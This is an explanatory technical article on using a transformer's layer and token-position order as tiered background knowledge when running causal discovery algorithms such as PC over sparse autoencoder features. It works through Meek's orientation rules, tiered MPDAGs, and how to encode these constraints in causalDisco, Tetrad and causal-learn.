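# Using a neural network's layer order as background knowledge in causal discovery over its features

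## Features, causal graphs and the problem of edge direction

Causal discovery is the study of how to infer causes from data. Its algorithms take measurements of a set of variables and return a graph, with a node for each variable and arrows from causes to their direct effects. Statisticians and philosophers developed the field for subjects where experiments are too expensive or impossible. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) lists genomics, ecology, epidemiology and neuroscience among the field's applications. Direction is a persistent difficulty in all of them, because observations can show that two variables are connected without showing which one is the cause.

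Some researchers now run such algorithms on the internals of neural networks. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026), for example, presents graphs over concepts from a single layer of GPT-2 Medium, an older and fairly small language model. Unlike with a cell or an economy, anyone who has a neural network's weights can look up how its parts are connected and in which direction. Within one forward pass (a single run from input to output), a later layer cannot influence an earlier one.

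### From a transformer's layers to a list of variables

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and sends these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer has two blocks. An attention block takes in the residual stream at several positions and adds a mixture of what it finds there. An MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) then transforms each position separately and adds its own output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give the equations, here without the normalisation steps. Write h(ℓ) for the residual stream after layer ℓ and h′(ℓ) for its value between the two blocks:

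h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Attn and MLP have their own weights in each layer. The forward pass provides an order only because nothing on the right-hand side comes from a later layer. Blocks add to the stream and do not overwrite it. Layer 3's contribution is still there at layer 20 unless a block in between cancels it, so an early value can act on a much later one without passing through any particular intermediate.

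The network's computation graph is known, and it records each operation's inputs and outputs. It is large even for short texts. For a text of 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers and 32 attention heads, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) counts 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 edges. But these nodes are whole vectors, and a vector with thousands of entries is a poor variable for a causal graph.

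Single neurons are awkward units because one neuron tends to respond to several different kinds of thing (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Interpretability researchers therefore look for directions in the space of activations. A standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model trained to reconstruct an activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set.

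An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activation vector h by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function, which gives a much longer vector z = σ(Wh + b). The decoder multiplies z by a matrix D whose columns are the learned directions, and the product Dz should come close to h. In the basic version, training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the squared distance punishes poor reconstruction and the penalty on the absolute values in z pushes most of them to zero. A common variant, the Top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z for each activation vector.

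Each entry of z is a feature in the sense required for a causal graph. It is a scalar variable read from the network's activations, and for every prompt it has a value (usually zero) at a given layer and token position. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, for structures that correspond to a human-interpretable concept and causally affect what the model does. A discovery algorithm starts with only the scalar, without any information about its effects.

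*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses one SAE after each of the 26 layers of a Gemma model (one of Google's open-weight models) in its feature experiments, for a total of 425,984 latents, the scalar entries of z. These latents do not capture everything in the residual stream, so the experiments must add back the part that the SAEs fail to reconstruct, called the error term, to keep the model's outputs the same.

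A forward pass usually contains no randomness, so the statistical variation comes from the inputs. An analyst runs the network on many prompts, and each prompt yields one row of feature values. "Probability" refers to the distribution of those values over the chosen prompts.

### What independence has to do with causes

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) is a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. Glymour and colleagues explain that, under the causal reading, an arrow X → Y means that if an experimenter holds every other variable in the graph fixed, forcing X to vary will make Y vary, but forcing Y to vary will not change X.

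Without experiments, the evidence for such arrows comes from conditional independence. X and Y are conditionally independent given a set of variables S if learning X adds no information about Y once the values in S are known. Under the causal Markov assumption, every variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Once a variable's direct causes are known, its more remote causes therefore add no information about it.

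D-separation is a graphical test that extends the idea to any two variables and any conditioning set. A collider on a path is a node where two arrowheads meet, such as B in A → B ← C. A conditioning set S blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. If S blocks every path between X and Y, the graph implies that X and Y are independent given S.

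Causal discovery has to infer the graph from the data, which requires faithfulness, the assumption that every conditional independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the causal graph. Faithfulness can fail when causal effects cancel out. Suppose A acts on B with coefficient 0.8, B acts on C with coefficient 0.5, and A also acts directly on C with coefficient −0.4. The effects along the two routes from A to C sum to 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0, so A and C look unrelated even though A is a direct cause of C.

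The other assumption is causal sufficiency, which means that no common cause of the measured variables is missing from the data. If an unmeasured variable drives both X and Y, the two will remain statistically dependent whatever else the analyst conditions on, and an algorithm that assumes sufficiency will draw an edge between them. This is a strong assumption for a graph over a few hundred of 425,984 features, especially when there is also an error term.

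### The PC algorithm

PC, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is one of the oldest algorithms that rely on these assumptions, and many later algorithms use it as their first stage. *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) describes it in three steps. A four-variable example from Glymour and colleagues illustrates the steps. The true graph has X → Z, Y → Z and Z → W, and the algorithm is given only the independences.

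In its first step, PC starts with an undirected edge between every pair of variables, six edges in this case, and deletes an edge as soon as it finds that its two variables are independent given some set of other variables. It tries the empty set first and deletes X - Y because X and Y are unconditionally independent. Next it tries single variables and deletes X - W and Y - W, because X and W are independent given Z, and so are Y and W. The remaining edges, X - Z, Y - Z and Z - W, form the skeleton, a causal graph without arrowheads that shows only which variables are adjacent. PC also stores the separating set that justified each deletion.

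A naive search would test every pair of variables for independence given every subset of the other variables. PC needs far fewer tests because it draws its conditioning sets only from the current neighbours of the two variables. This is enough because any two non-adjacent variables in a DAG are independent given the parents of one of them, and a variable's parents are among its neighbours.

In step two, PC orients colliders. It looks for triples in which the outer two variables each share an edge with the middle one but not with each other. X - Z - Y is such a triple, and PC deleted the edge X - Y without conditioning on Z. If Z were a link in a chain or a common cause, PC could have separated X from Y only by conditioning on Z. So both arrows must point into Z, giving X → Z ← Y. PC does not orient X - Z - W as a collider, because it separated X from W by conditioning on Z.

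Colliders stand out because conditioning on them makes their independent causes dependent, which is the opposite of the usual effect. If a feature is active exactly when at least one of two unrelated causes is present, then anyone who knows that the feature is active and that one cause is absent can infer that the other is present.

Step three propagates these directions. Z - W must become Z → W, because the reverse arrow would make Z a collider between X and W, and step two has already excluded that. In general PC applies three rules until nothing changes:

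- If X → Y and Y - Z, with X and Z not adjacent, orient Y → Z. Otherwise a new collider would appear.
- If X → Z → Y and X - Y, orient X → Y. Otherwise there would be a cycle.
- If X - Y, and there are two further paths X - Z → Y and X - W → Y with Z and W not adjacent, orient X → Y. The reverse would force either a cycle or a new collider.

Every edge in the example gets an arrowhead, but PC often leaves some edges undirected. Under faithfulness and causal sufficiency, and with perfect knowledge of the independences, PC provably returns the CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph). This graph represents all the DAGs with the same conditional independences. An edge has an arrowhead if it points the same way in all of those DAGs, and is undirected otherwise. In a 1990 paper now available as *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (2013), Verma and Pearl proved that two DAGs are equivalent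 in this sense exactly when they have the same skeleton and the same colliders with non-adjacent parents.

With real data, PC has to judge independence using statistical tests, and an early error changes which tests it runs later. Colombo and Maathuis ran PC on the activity of 5,361 yeast genes in 63 organisms, with the genes listed in 25 random orders. (This is the order of columns in the data, not causal order.) Each skeleton had roughly 5,000 edges. About 1,500 edges appeared under every listing, while about 2,000 appeared under half of them or fewer. A network can supply far more than 63 samples, which should help, but the number of variables is also much larger. Glymour and colleagues say PC can handle tens of thousands of variables or more if the graph is sparse and the tests are quick to compute, so an analyst of SAE features will probably have to choose a subset first.

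### Three features and an undirected path

The problem of edge direction is separate from sampling error and remains even with unlimited data. Suppose feature A influences feature B, B influences feature C, and there is no other connection. PC starts with all three edges, finds that A and C are independent given B, and deletes the edge between them. Because B is in the separating set, it is not a collider. Without a collider, PC has no arrowheads to propagate, so it leaves A - B - C undirected.

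It could not have done better from independences alone. The chain A → B → C factorises the joint distribution as P(A) P(B|A) P(C|B). Since P(A) P(B|A) and P(B) P(A|B) are both equal to P(A, B), and the same swap works for B and C, the distribution can take any of three forms:

P(A) P(B|A) P(C|B) = P(B) P(A|B) P(C|B) = P(C) P(B|C) P(A|B)

The middle form corresponds to the fork A ← B → C, where B is a common cause, and the last form corresponds to the reversed chain A ← B ← C. All three graphs imply that A and C are independent given B, and none implies any other independence.

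Suppose each feature has variance 1 and the graph is the chain A → B → C, where B is 0.8A plus noise and C is 0.5B plus noise. The correlations are 0.8 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.4 between A and C. The fork A ← B → C, with A as 0.8B plus noise and C as 0.5B plus noise, gives the same correlations, and so does the reversed chain. If the noise is Gaussian, the three distributions are identical, and no number of prompts can distinguish them. Only the collider A → B ← C would look different, because A and C would be independent until we conditioned on B. Some methods can tell a chain from its reverse by assuming more about the data, such as linear effects with non-Gaussian noise. Glymour and colleagues review several.

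The order of layers in the forward pass can also determine edge direction. Let A come from the residual stream after layer 5, B after layer 6 and C after layer 7. The reversed chain would need layer 7 to influence layer 6, and the fork would need layer 6 to influence layer 5. Neither is possible within a pass, which leaves only A → B → C. But the order does not show whether two features are adjacent. Bang and Didelez (2023), in *Do we become wiser with time?*, illustrate this with two variables: if A comes before B, there may be an arrow from A to B or no edge at all, and A → B follows only if they are also known to be adjacent. The order also does not help if A, B and C all come from layer 6, because it then rules out none of the three graphs.

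Researchers can also intervene directly on a network's internal variables, which epidemiologists can rarely do with theirs. In activation patching, they replace an internal activation with its value from another run and measure what changes downstream. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes running the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with some activations copied from a run on "The Louvre is in", to see how far the output moves from Rome towards Paris.

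Causal discovery exists largely because researchers usually can't run such experiments, but experiments on a network's features are routine. This raises the questions of how much layer order determines about which edges exist and which way they point, and whether a discovery algorithm is still worth running when the order is known and interventions are available for the rest.

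## Turning the forward pass into an order over features

A discovery algorithm can use the layer order only as a restriction on the arrows in its graph. Bang and Didelez write such background knowledge as a pair K = (R, F), where R is the set of edges the graph must contain and F is the set it must not contain. To represent knowledge about order, they define a tiered ordering, a map τ that assigns each variable a tier number from 1 to T. If τ(A) < τ(B), the arrow B → A goes into F, while R stays empty.

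The definition implies three properties:

- Uniqueness: no variable belongs to more than one tier.
- Completeness: every variable belongs to some tier.
- Transitivity: if τ(A) ≤ τ(B) and τ(B) ≤ τ(C), then τ(A) ≤ τ(C).

Several variables may share a tier. In *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information*, Larsen, Ekstrøm and Petersen (2025) call an edge between two tiers a cross-tier edge and an edge within one tier an in-tier edge. The ordering forbids one direction of every possible cross-tier edge and does not restrict in-tier edges.

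Epidemiologists use tiered orderings for long-running health studies, where each wave of data collection is a tier. A factory is a closer analogy to a neural network. In *causalAssembly*, Göbler, Windisch and colleagues (2023) use 98 measurements from ten consecutive processes on an assembly line, and they allow arrows between processes to point only from earlier processes to later ones. Bang and Didelez assume that the background knowledge is correct. For a neural network, anyone can check that it is correct by reading the forward-pass code.

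### Numbering the blocks of a transformer

The simplest ordering sets τ to the layer number. This is enough if every feature comes from the residual stream after some layer. A model with 26 layers then has 26 tiers.

It is too coarse if some features come from the outputs of individual blocks. In a standard layer the MLP block runs after attention, so a feature of layer 3's attention output can influence a feature of layer 3's MLP output at the same position, but not the other way round. Following the order of computation through layer ℓ gives four sites with a tier each:

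- attention output: 4ℓ − 3
- residual stream between the blocks: 4ℓ − 2
- MLP output: 4ℓ − 1
- residual stream after the layer: 4ℓ

The 26-layer model now has 104 tiers. Layer 3's MLP output is in tier 11 and layer 4's attention output is in tier 13.

Some transformers, including GPT-J and the Pythia models, run the two blocks in parallel:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h(ℓ−1))

Here neither block receives the other's output, so no arrow between them is possible within a layer. The four-tier numbering would not forbid any real edge in such a model. But if an algorithm wrongly kept an edge between an attention feature and an MLP feature of the same layer, perhaps because both respond to something the analyst did not measure, the numbering would turn that edge into an arrow from attention to MLP. It is better to put the two outputs in one tier and separately forbid arrows between them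 in both directions.

Bang and Didelez call one ordering finer than another if it keeps all of the other's distinctions between tiers and may add more. The finer ordering therefore forbids every edge that the other forbids. They suggest merging tiers whose order is uncertain or disputed. An analyst who is unsure whether a tool recorded activations before or after a block can do the same. Merging two tiers only loses some information, whereas putting them in the wrong order forbids edges that may exist.

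### Adding token position

Layer numbers ignore the other half of a feature's address, its token position. Only attention blocks move information between positions, and language models that generate text use causal attention, which means that the block at position p reads positions 1 to p and never a later one. ("Causal" refers here only to this left-to-right restriction.)

Take features from the residual stream after each layer, and write (ℓ, p) for the site at layer ℓ and position p. Within one forward pass, a feature at (ℓ, p) can influence a feature at (m, q) only if

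ℓ < m and p ≤ q.

Let A be a feature at layer 2, position 5, and B a feature at layer 3, position 2. Neither can affect the other. B is in a later layer than A, and layer 3 at position 2 reads only positions 1 and 2 of layer 2's output. A tiered ordering based on layer number forbids B → A but permits A → B. If A and B are statistically dependent, for example because both respond to the token at position 1, an algorithm given only the layer numbers may connect them and will then draw A → B.

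No choice of tier numbers solves this, because a tiered ordering can never forbid both directions between two variables. It forbids one direction if their tiers differ and neither if they share a tier. The wiring imposes a partial order, in which some pairs of sites are unranked. Bang and Didelez describe pairwise knowledge of this kind, where one variable is known not to cause another, as a "non-complete version" of tiered knowledge. Their results about tiered orderings therefore do not automatically hold for the partial order.

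The partial order is still easy to construct. Layer numbers provide one valid tiered ordering, and positions provide another because a later position never influences an earlier one. In the example, the first ordering forbids B → A and the second forbids A → B. Together, the two orderings forbid every impossible edge between sites except those from an earlier position to a later one within the same layer.

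That remaining direction is also impossible within a pass. Suppose two layer 3 features are at positions 2 and 5. Layer 3 computes its output at position 5 from layer 2's output at positions 1 to 5. Layer 3's own output at position 2 can't reach position 5 until the attention block of layer 4. The two features may well be correlated, since they share inputs from layer 2 and below, but neither influences the other.

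Adding position to the order rules out edges between many pairs of features. With one feature at each of 10 positions in each of 26 layers, there are 260 features and 33,670 pairs. Layer numbers alone permit one direction for the 32,500 pairs in different layers and both directions for the 1,170 pairs within a layer, so every pair can still have an edge. The partial order permits one direction for 17,875 pairs and rules out any edge for the remaining 15,795, which are 47% of all pairs.

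When block outputs are separate sites, the rule must also require an attention block between two sites if the second is at a later position. Layer 3's attention output at position 2 cannot affect layer 3's MLP output at position 5, even though the MLP output is later in both computation order and position, because that layer's attention block has already run. Some models also have attention layers that read only a limited window of recent positions, which removes more paths. Encoder models such as BERT have attention in both directions, so position provides no order in them. In all these designs, one site can affect another only if the computation graph has a path from the first to the second.

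### Text that the model generates itself

When a model writes text, it samples a token from the distribution that its last layer produces, appends that token to the input, and uses it to compute the next position. Late layers at one position can therefore influence early layers at later positions. For example, layer 20 at position 5 can influence which token the model samples for position 6, and that token determines what layer 1 receives there.

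In generated text, a path from a late layer to an early one always leads to a later position, so the ordering should go by position first and use the layer only to rank sites at the same position. With 26 layers, τ = 26(p − 1) + ℓ does this. It puts layer 20 at position 5 in tier 124 and layer 3 at position 6 in tier 133, which permits an arrow from the first to the second. If the graph also includes the sampled tokens as variables, this arrow is unnecessary, because every such path passes through a token. The stricter partial order then applies again to all edges between features.

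Researchers often collect activations by running a finished transcript through the model in a single pass. Intervening on layer 20 during this pass cannot change the text. But across many transcripts, the layer 20 activation at position 5 still helps predict the next token, because it helped determine that token when the model wrote the text. An analyst who leaves out the tokens and applies the single-pass order to this data would forbid arrows that represent real influences during writing.

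### Features without an obvious tier

An SAE latent has the same tier as the activation vector its encoder takes as input. All latents of one SAE at one position share that input and therefore a tier, so the tier order does not restrict edges between them.

A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature's tier should be where it reads, because only activations up to that point can affect its value. Suppose a feature reads at layer 5 and writes to layers 5 to 26. Placing it at layer 26 would forbid an arrow from it to a feature that reads at layer 8, even though it could influence that feature.

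Crosscoders are harder, because each of their features reads from several layers at once. A crosscoder over layers 5 to 8 computes the value of its feature i as

zᵢ = σ(wᵢ₅·h(5) + wᵢ₆·h(6) + wᵢ₇·h(7) + wᵢ₈·h(8) + bᵢ)

where each w is a vector of weights and bᵢ is a bias. This feature belongs to four tiers, so uniqueness fails. Some constraints survive: the feature cannot influence anything at layer 4 or earlier, and nothing at layer 9 or later can influence it. In between, both directions are open. A feature at layer 6 may respond to what the crosscoder feature picks up at layer 5 and also change what it picks up at layer 7. That is a loop, which no DAG can represent.

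Some software lets an analyst leave such variables outside the tiers. *Creating the Knowledge Box for Search (Causal Discovery)*, a worked example for the discovery program Tetrad, has 175 variables about open-source software projects. The analysts put 18 of them into two tiers, for the current and the next time period, and let the other 157 "float" without constraints. Floating variables make the ordering incomplete, so the algorithm can draw an impossible influence in two steps even when the direct arrow is forbidden. For example, if U is a floating crosscoder feature, the algorithm can draw one arrow from a layer-10 feature to U and another from U to a layer-3 feature, which together form a path from layer 10 to layer 3.

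Splitting the crosscoder feature into the separate products wᵢₗ·h(ℓ) avoids the problem, because each product is a scalar from a single layer and so has a unique tier. However, the split replaces one sparse variable with four that are not sparse, because the nonlinear function σ acts only on their sum.

Averages over token positions are common because a variable such as "latent 812 at position 5" is comparable across prompts only if the prompts share a template. Within a single pass over a given text, averaging removes the position constraints but preserves the layer order, since an average of layer-5 activations doesn't depend on later layers. In generated text, however, layer 20 at position 5 can influence layer 3 at position 6. Both values enter their layers' averages, so the two averages can influence each other and the layer order no longer holds for them.

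In recurrent and looped networks, the same weights run repeatedly, so a layer's output can affect that layer's own later input. Unrolling the network solves this by treating each application of a layer as a separate layer. If a looped transformer runs a block of 4 layers three times, layer ℓ in round k becomes unrolled layer 4(k − 1) + ℓ, so layer 2 in the third round becomes layer 10. A feature read in every round becomes three variables, which are then ordered by unrolled layer as in an ordinary transformer.

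A recurrent network that reads text one step at a time has a partial order over layers and time steps. A recurrent layer reads its own state from the previous step, so a direct edge between different steps at the same layer is possible, unlike in a transformer. Bang and Didelez note that their results extend to time series, although time series models usually add assumptions that tiers do not express, such as that each variable depends on its own past and that the structure stays the same over time. The second assumption is natural for an unrolled recurrent network because it uses the same weights at every step.

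### Encoding the order in software

Discovery programs generally accept the order either as tiers or as a list of forbidden edges. The R package causalDisco translates tiers into forbidden edges internally, according to its tutorial *Incorporating Knowledge*. The tutorial's example has three tiers of two variables, which produce 12 forbidden edges in total. In general, T tiers of n variables produce n²T(T − 1)/2 forbidden edges, so 20 features from each of 26 layers would need 130,000. Tiers are much shorter to write, but they cannot express the position constraints.

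The two formats can be combined. Take four features from layers 2 and 3 at positions 2 and 5, with names such as L2P5 for layer 2, position 5. In the package's notation, where `%!-->%` forbids an arrow, the full single-pass order is:

```
knowledge(
  tier(
    2 ~ c(L2P2, L2P5),
    3 ~ c(L3P2, L3P5)
  ),
  L2P5 %!-->% L3P2,
  L2P2 %!-->% L2P5,
  L2P5 %!-->% L2P2,
  L3P2 %!-->% L3P5,
  L3P5 %!-->% L3P2
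)
```

There are 12 possible arrows between four variables. The tiers forbid the four that lead from layer 3 to layer 2, and the five extra lines forbid the four arrows within layers and A → B from the earlier example. Three remain: L2P2 → L3P2, L2P2 → L3P5 and L2P5 → L3P5. With more features, a short script can generate the extra lines by looping over all pairs of sites. The same loop works for causal-learn, a Python library that takes forbidden arrows through its BackgroundKnowledge object.

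The *Knowledge Box* page of Tetrad's manual describes tiers, forbidden edges and required edges. Tetrad's tier editor also has a "Forbid Within Tier" checkbox, which forbids all edges inside a tier. This suits a tier that holds one feature per position. If a tier also holds several latents from the same site, the checkbox forbids edges among those too, and an analyst who wants to allow those edges has to list the other forbidden pairs by hand.

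Which constraints an algorithm accepts depends on its implementation. An older version of causalDisco, documented in *Tools for Causal Discovery on Observational Data* (2024), requires the analyst to assign every variable to exactly one period by putting the period's name at the start of the variable's name. The analyst must therefore choose a layer arbitrarily for each crosscoder feature. The newer version can pass constraints to several other packages. One of them, pcalg, can forbid an edge only in both directions, so it can rule out edges between different positions of the same layer but can't use the layer order.

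The tutorial lists all types of knowledge as supported for Tetrad's algorithms, but a February 2026 test file in causalDisco (2026) marks the combination of tiers and required edges as unsupported for Tetrad's version of FCI, an algorithm similar to PC that allows for unmeasured common causes. Layer order involves no required edges, so it does not need that combination, and later versions may have fixed the problem. The test also searches the finished graph for arrows that violate the tiers, which is a useful precaution with any of these programs.

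## What layer order settles about the direction of edges

Suppose PC has returned the correct CPDAG for a set of features, and some of its edges are undirected. To add the layer order, an analyst first orients every undirected cross-tier edge from the earlier tier to the later one. These arrows can determine the direction of other edges, so the analyst then applies Meek's first rule until it orients no more edges. Bang and Didelez call the result a tiered MPDAG (maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graph). It represents every DAG that has the right conditional independences and respects the order.

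Meek's first rule is one of the three rules PC applies at the end. It turns A → B - C into A → B → C when A and C are not adjacent, because C → B would create a new collider at B.

Let A be a layer-5 feature, and let B and C be layer-6 features. The layer order gives A → B but does not directly orient B - C. In the data, B is in the set that separates A from C, so B is not a collider, and the remaining edge must be B → C. The order has therefore helped orient an edge between two features in the same layer. Tiered background knowledge allows such edges, although the wiring of a feedforward layer does not. Forbidding them makes orienting edges much simpler, but Bang and Didelez's results cover the general case.

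### Seven edges in three tiers

Bang and Didelez illustrate the procedure with a seven-node graph that has A and B in tier 1, C, D and E in tier 2, and F and G in tier 3. *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (Bang, Witte and colleagues, 2024) gives a version of the example with variables from a children's health study, where E is well-being and its two causes are breastfeeding (B) and sleep (D).

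| Edge in the CPDAG | Edge in the tiered MPDAG | What determines the direction |
|---|---|---|
| B → E | B → E | collider at E |
| D → E | D → E | collider at E |
| A - C | A → C | tier order |
| C - F | C → F | tier order |
| C - D | C → D | first rule, because of A → C |
| F - G | F → G | first rule, because of C → F |
| A - B | A - B | nothing |

The number of directed edges rises from two to six. A - B stays undirected because both nodes are in tier 1 and no arrow leads into either of them.

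The tier order also reduces the number of possible DAGs from six to two. The five undirected edges of the CPDAG form a tree over six nodes, and such a tree has exactly one orientation without colliders for each starting node, so the CPDAG represents six DAGs. Only the two that start at A or B contain A → C, as the tier order requires.

### Why one rule is enough

In *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* (2013, first published in 1995), Meek allowed any set of required and forbidden arrows as background knowledge, which required adding a fourth rule to PC's three. The fourth rule applies when A → B → D, A and D are not adjacent, and C shares an edge with all three. If C - D is undirected, it becomes C → D. The reverse, D → C, would force B → C and then A → C to avoid cycles, making C a new collider between A and D. Meek proved that once none of the four rules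 can direct another edge, any edge still undirected could point either way.

A tier order needs only the first rule, provided that the starting point is a CPDAG. Bang and Didelez prove this by showing that the patterns that call for the other three rules never arise. Suppose the tier order has just supplied some arrows:

- The second rule orients A → C when A → B → C. If the order supplied A → B and B → C, then τ(A) < τ(B) < τ(C). A - C is therefore a cross-tier edge too and already has its arrow.
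- The third rule needs a collider with non-adjacent parents. A correct order cannot create a new one, so the whole pattern would already have been in the CPDAG, and PC would have dealt with it.
- In the fourth rule's pattern, A is in an earlier tier than B, and B in an earlier tier than D. If C is in A's tier or an earlier one, it is also earlier than D, and the order gives C → D directly. If C is later than A, the order gives A → C, and the first rule then gives C → D.

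The full proof also covers arrows that come from the first rule. It relies on the CPDAG being complete before the analyst adds the layer order. An analyst who adds the order earlier, when only the colliders have arrows, still needs all four rules.

### Which edges can stay undirected

Unlike tiers, knowledge from experiments can leave a partially directed cycle in the graph, which is a loop that mixes arrows with undirected edges and whose arrows all point the same way round. Take three mutually adjacent features A, B and C with no arrows between them, and suppose an experiment establishes only A → B. None of the four rules adds an arrow, so the graph contains the partially directed cycle A → B - C - A. The undirected edges are now harder to read, because B - C and C - A can each point either way, but B → C → A is impossible because it would form a cycle with A → B.

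A tier order that puts A before B cannot produce this loop, because C also has a tier. If C is in A's tier, the order gives C → B. If C is in B's tier, the order gives A → C. If C is in any other tier, the order directs both of C's edges.

Bang and Didelez prove that no tiered MPDAG has a partially directed cycle. A cycle with an arrow that comes straight from the order would have to move to a later tier at least once and never to an earlier one, so it could not return to its starting point. Arrows from the first rule need a longer argument.

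The theorem limits where undirected edges can remain. Suppose a tiered MPDAG contains A → B and B - C. A and C must be adjacent, since otherwise the first rule would have oriented B → C. The edge between them must be A → C, because an undirected edge or C → A would complete a partially directed cycle. Every feature with an arrow into B therefore also has an arrow into C. The same argument works from C to B and along any longer undirected path, so features connected by undirected edges all have the same parents. Meek had already proved this property for CPDAGs.

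So if undirected paths connect a group of features, all of them have the same parents outside the group. They are also in the same tier, because every edge between tiers is directed. No directed edge can join two members, since it would complete a partially directed cycle with the undirected path that connects them.

The direction of an edge between two layer-6 features can stay ambiguous only if every other measured feature with an arrow into one of them also has an arrow into the other. A single layer-5 feature that acts directly on only one of the two is therefore enough to orient the edge.

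### How many graphs remain

Bang and Didelez also show that each undirected group is chordal. This means every cycle of four or more features has a shortcut, an edge between two features that are not next to each other on the cycle. The reasoning comes from Meek's proof for CPDAGs. Without a shortcut, the feature that came last in the causal order would receive arrows from both its neighbours on the cycle. Those neighbours are not adjacent, so the feature would be a new collider.

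Each group can take any of its valid orientations whatever the rest of the graph looks like, so the number of possible DAGs is the product of the groups' counts. These counts depend heavily on how dense each group is. A chain of four features has four valid orientations, one for each starting point. Four mutually adjacent features have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, one for each ordering, because any collider among them has adjacent parents and so no ordering is excluded. With two groups of four mutually adjacent features, 24 × 24 = 576 DAGs remain.

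Bang and colleagues give an intermediate case, in which A, B, C and D have every possible edge except the one between A and D. The CPDAG represents ten DAGs. If D is in a later tier than the rest, the tier order orients B → D and C → D. The edges among A, B and C stay undirected and can be oriented in six ways, so six of the ten DAGs remain.

The analyst does not always need to go through every order. The IDA algorithm estimates the effect of one feature on another by adjusting for the parents of the cause, once for each possible set of parents. In a group of four mutually adjacent features, any subset of the other three could be the cause's parents, so the 24 possible orders give at most eight estimates. The simplest version of IDA finds these sets by looking only at the cause's immediate neighbours. This can fail with general background knowledge, because a partially directed cycle may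 rule out a set that looks valid locally. Bang and Didelez prove, however, that this local method remains valid for tiered MPDAGs.

### Early tiers orient more edges than late ones

In the seven-edge example, the boundary between tiers 1 and 2 is enough to orient every edge that the full order orients. Merging tiers 2 and 3 leaves the graph unchanged, because the order still gives A → C and the first rule then orients C → D, C → F and F → G. Another ordering has four tiers, with A, B and C in the first, D and E in the second, and F and G in one tier each. It orients one edge fewer despite having more tiers, because A and C are now in the same tier.

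Bang and Didelez checked how general this is by simulating 24,000 random DAGs with 10 to 100 nodes, each divided into five tiers of equal size. For every DAG, they compared the full order with four coarser ones, which separated either early or late tiers in more or less detail. They then measured the share of all edges that were undirected in the CPDAG but directed in the tiered MPDAG. They used the true conditional independences, so sampling error did not affect the results.

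The full order necessarily oriented the most edges. Early tiers were more useful than equally detailed late tiers, and in dense graphs they could orient more edges than late tiers that were more detailed. The relative gain from tiers was larger in sparse graphs, where nodes had two neighbours on average, than in dense graphs, where they had five. This fits the first rule, which works only where two neighbours of a feature are not adjacent to each other.

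The first rule can never orient an edge whose two ends have the same other neighbours, which Bang and Didelez call a fully shielded edge. Only an order between the two ends can orient it, so among mutually adjacent features, every distinction between tiers orients edges that would otherwise stay unoriented. Mutually adjacent features may be common in transformers, because the residual stream allows a layer-5 feature to act on a layer-7 feature both directly and through a layer-6 feature, which makes all three adjacent.

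A network's layer order is complete and takes no work to obtain, so analysts rarely have a reason to use only part of it. The simulations are more useful to an analyst who has to merge tiers, for instance to include a crosscoder feature. Based on these results, merging late layers will usually lose fewer edge directions than merging early ones.

### When no edge can lie inside a tier

Within a forward pass, no feature is an input to another in its own tier, whether or not the two share a token position. If an edge stands for influence through the network's wiring, an analyst can therefore forbid all edges within a tier. *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025) points out that a tier order cannot express this additional constraint.

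With in-tier edges forbidden, the skeleton fixes the whole graph. The proof takes two lines:

1. Every edge in the skeleton connects two different tiers, because no other edge is allowed.
2. The order permits only one direction for such an edge, from the earlier tier to the later one.

The resulting graph cannot contain a cycle, because every arrow leads to a later tier. The analyst does not need to look for colliders or apply Meek's rules to orient the edges. Four mutually adjacent features must come from four different layers, so they have exactly one possible order instead of as many as 24.

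With 20 features from each of 26 layers, there are 134,940 pairs of features. The ban on in-tier edges removes 4,940 of them. For each of the other 130,000 pairs, layer order fixes the direction of any edge, so causal discovery only has to determine whether there is one.

In a single pass, token position constraints rule out some edges between layers altogether, but the layer numbers alone give the right direction for every edge in a correct skeleton.

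The proof does require each feature to have a single tier, so it does not cover crosscoder features.

### What the results assume

Bang and Didelez assume that both the CPDAG and the order are correct, but the CPDAG comes from statistical tests and may contradict the order. Meek's procedure stops and reports a failure if the CPDAG already contains a forbidden arrow. A cruder solution is to reverse such arrows after the algorithm has finished, but by then the mistake may have affected other edges.

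Bang and colleagues give an example with A in tier 1 and B, C and D in tier 2. The true arrows are A → C, A → D, B → D and C → D. One faulty test result has A and B independent given D, which suggests that D is not a collider between them. The algorithm still finds the other collider, B → D ← C. If it applies Meek's rules before it adds the tier order, the first rule gives D → A and the rule against cycles then gives C → A, and both arrows point from tier 2 to tier 1. If it adds the tier order first, it gets A → C and A → D, and the result is the true graph despite the faulty test.

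When edges within a tier are forbidden, mistakes about colliders do not affect the direction of any edge, because each edge's direction depends only on the tiers of its two endpoints. A missing or extra edge is still an error, but it does not reverse any other edge.

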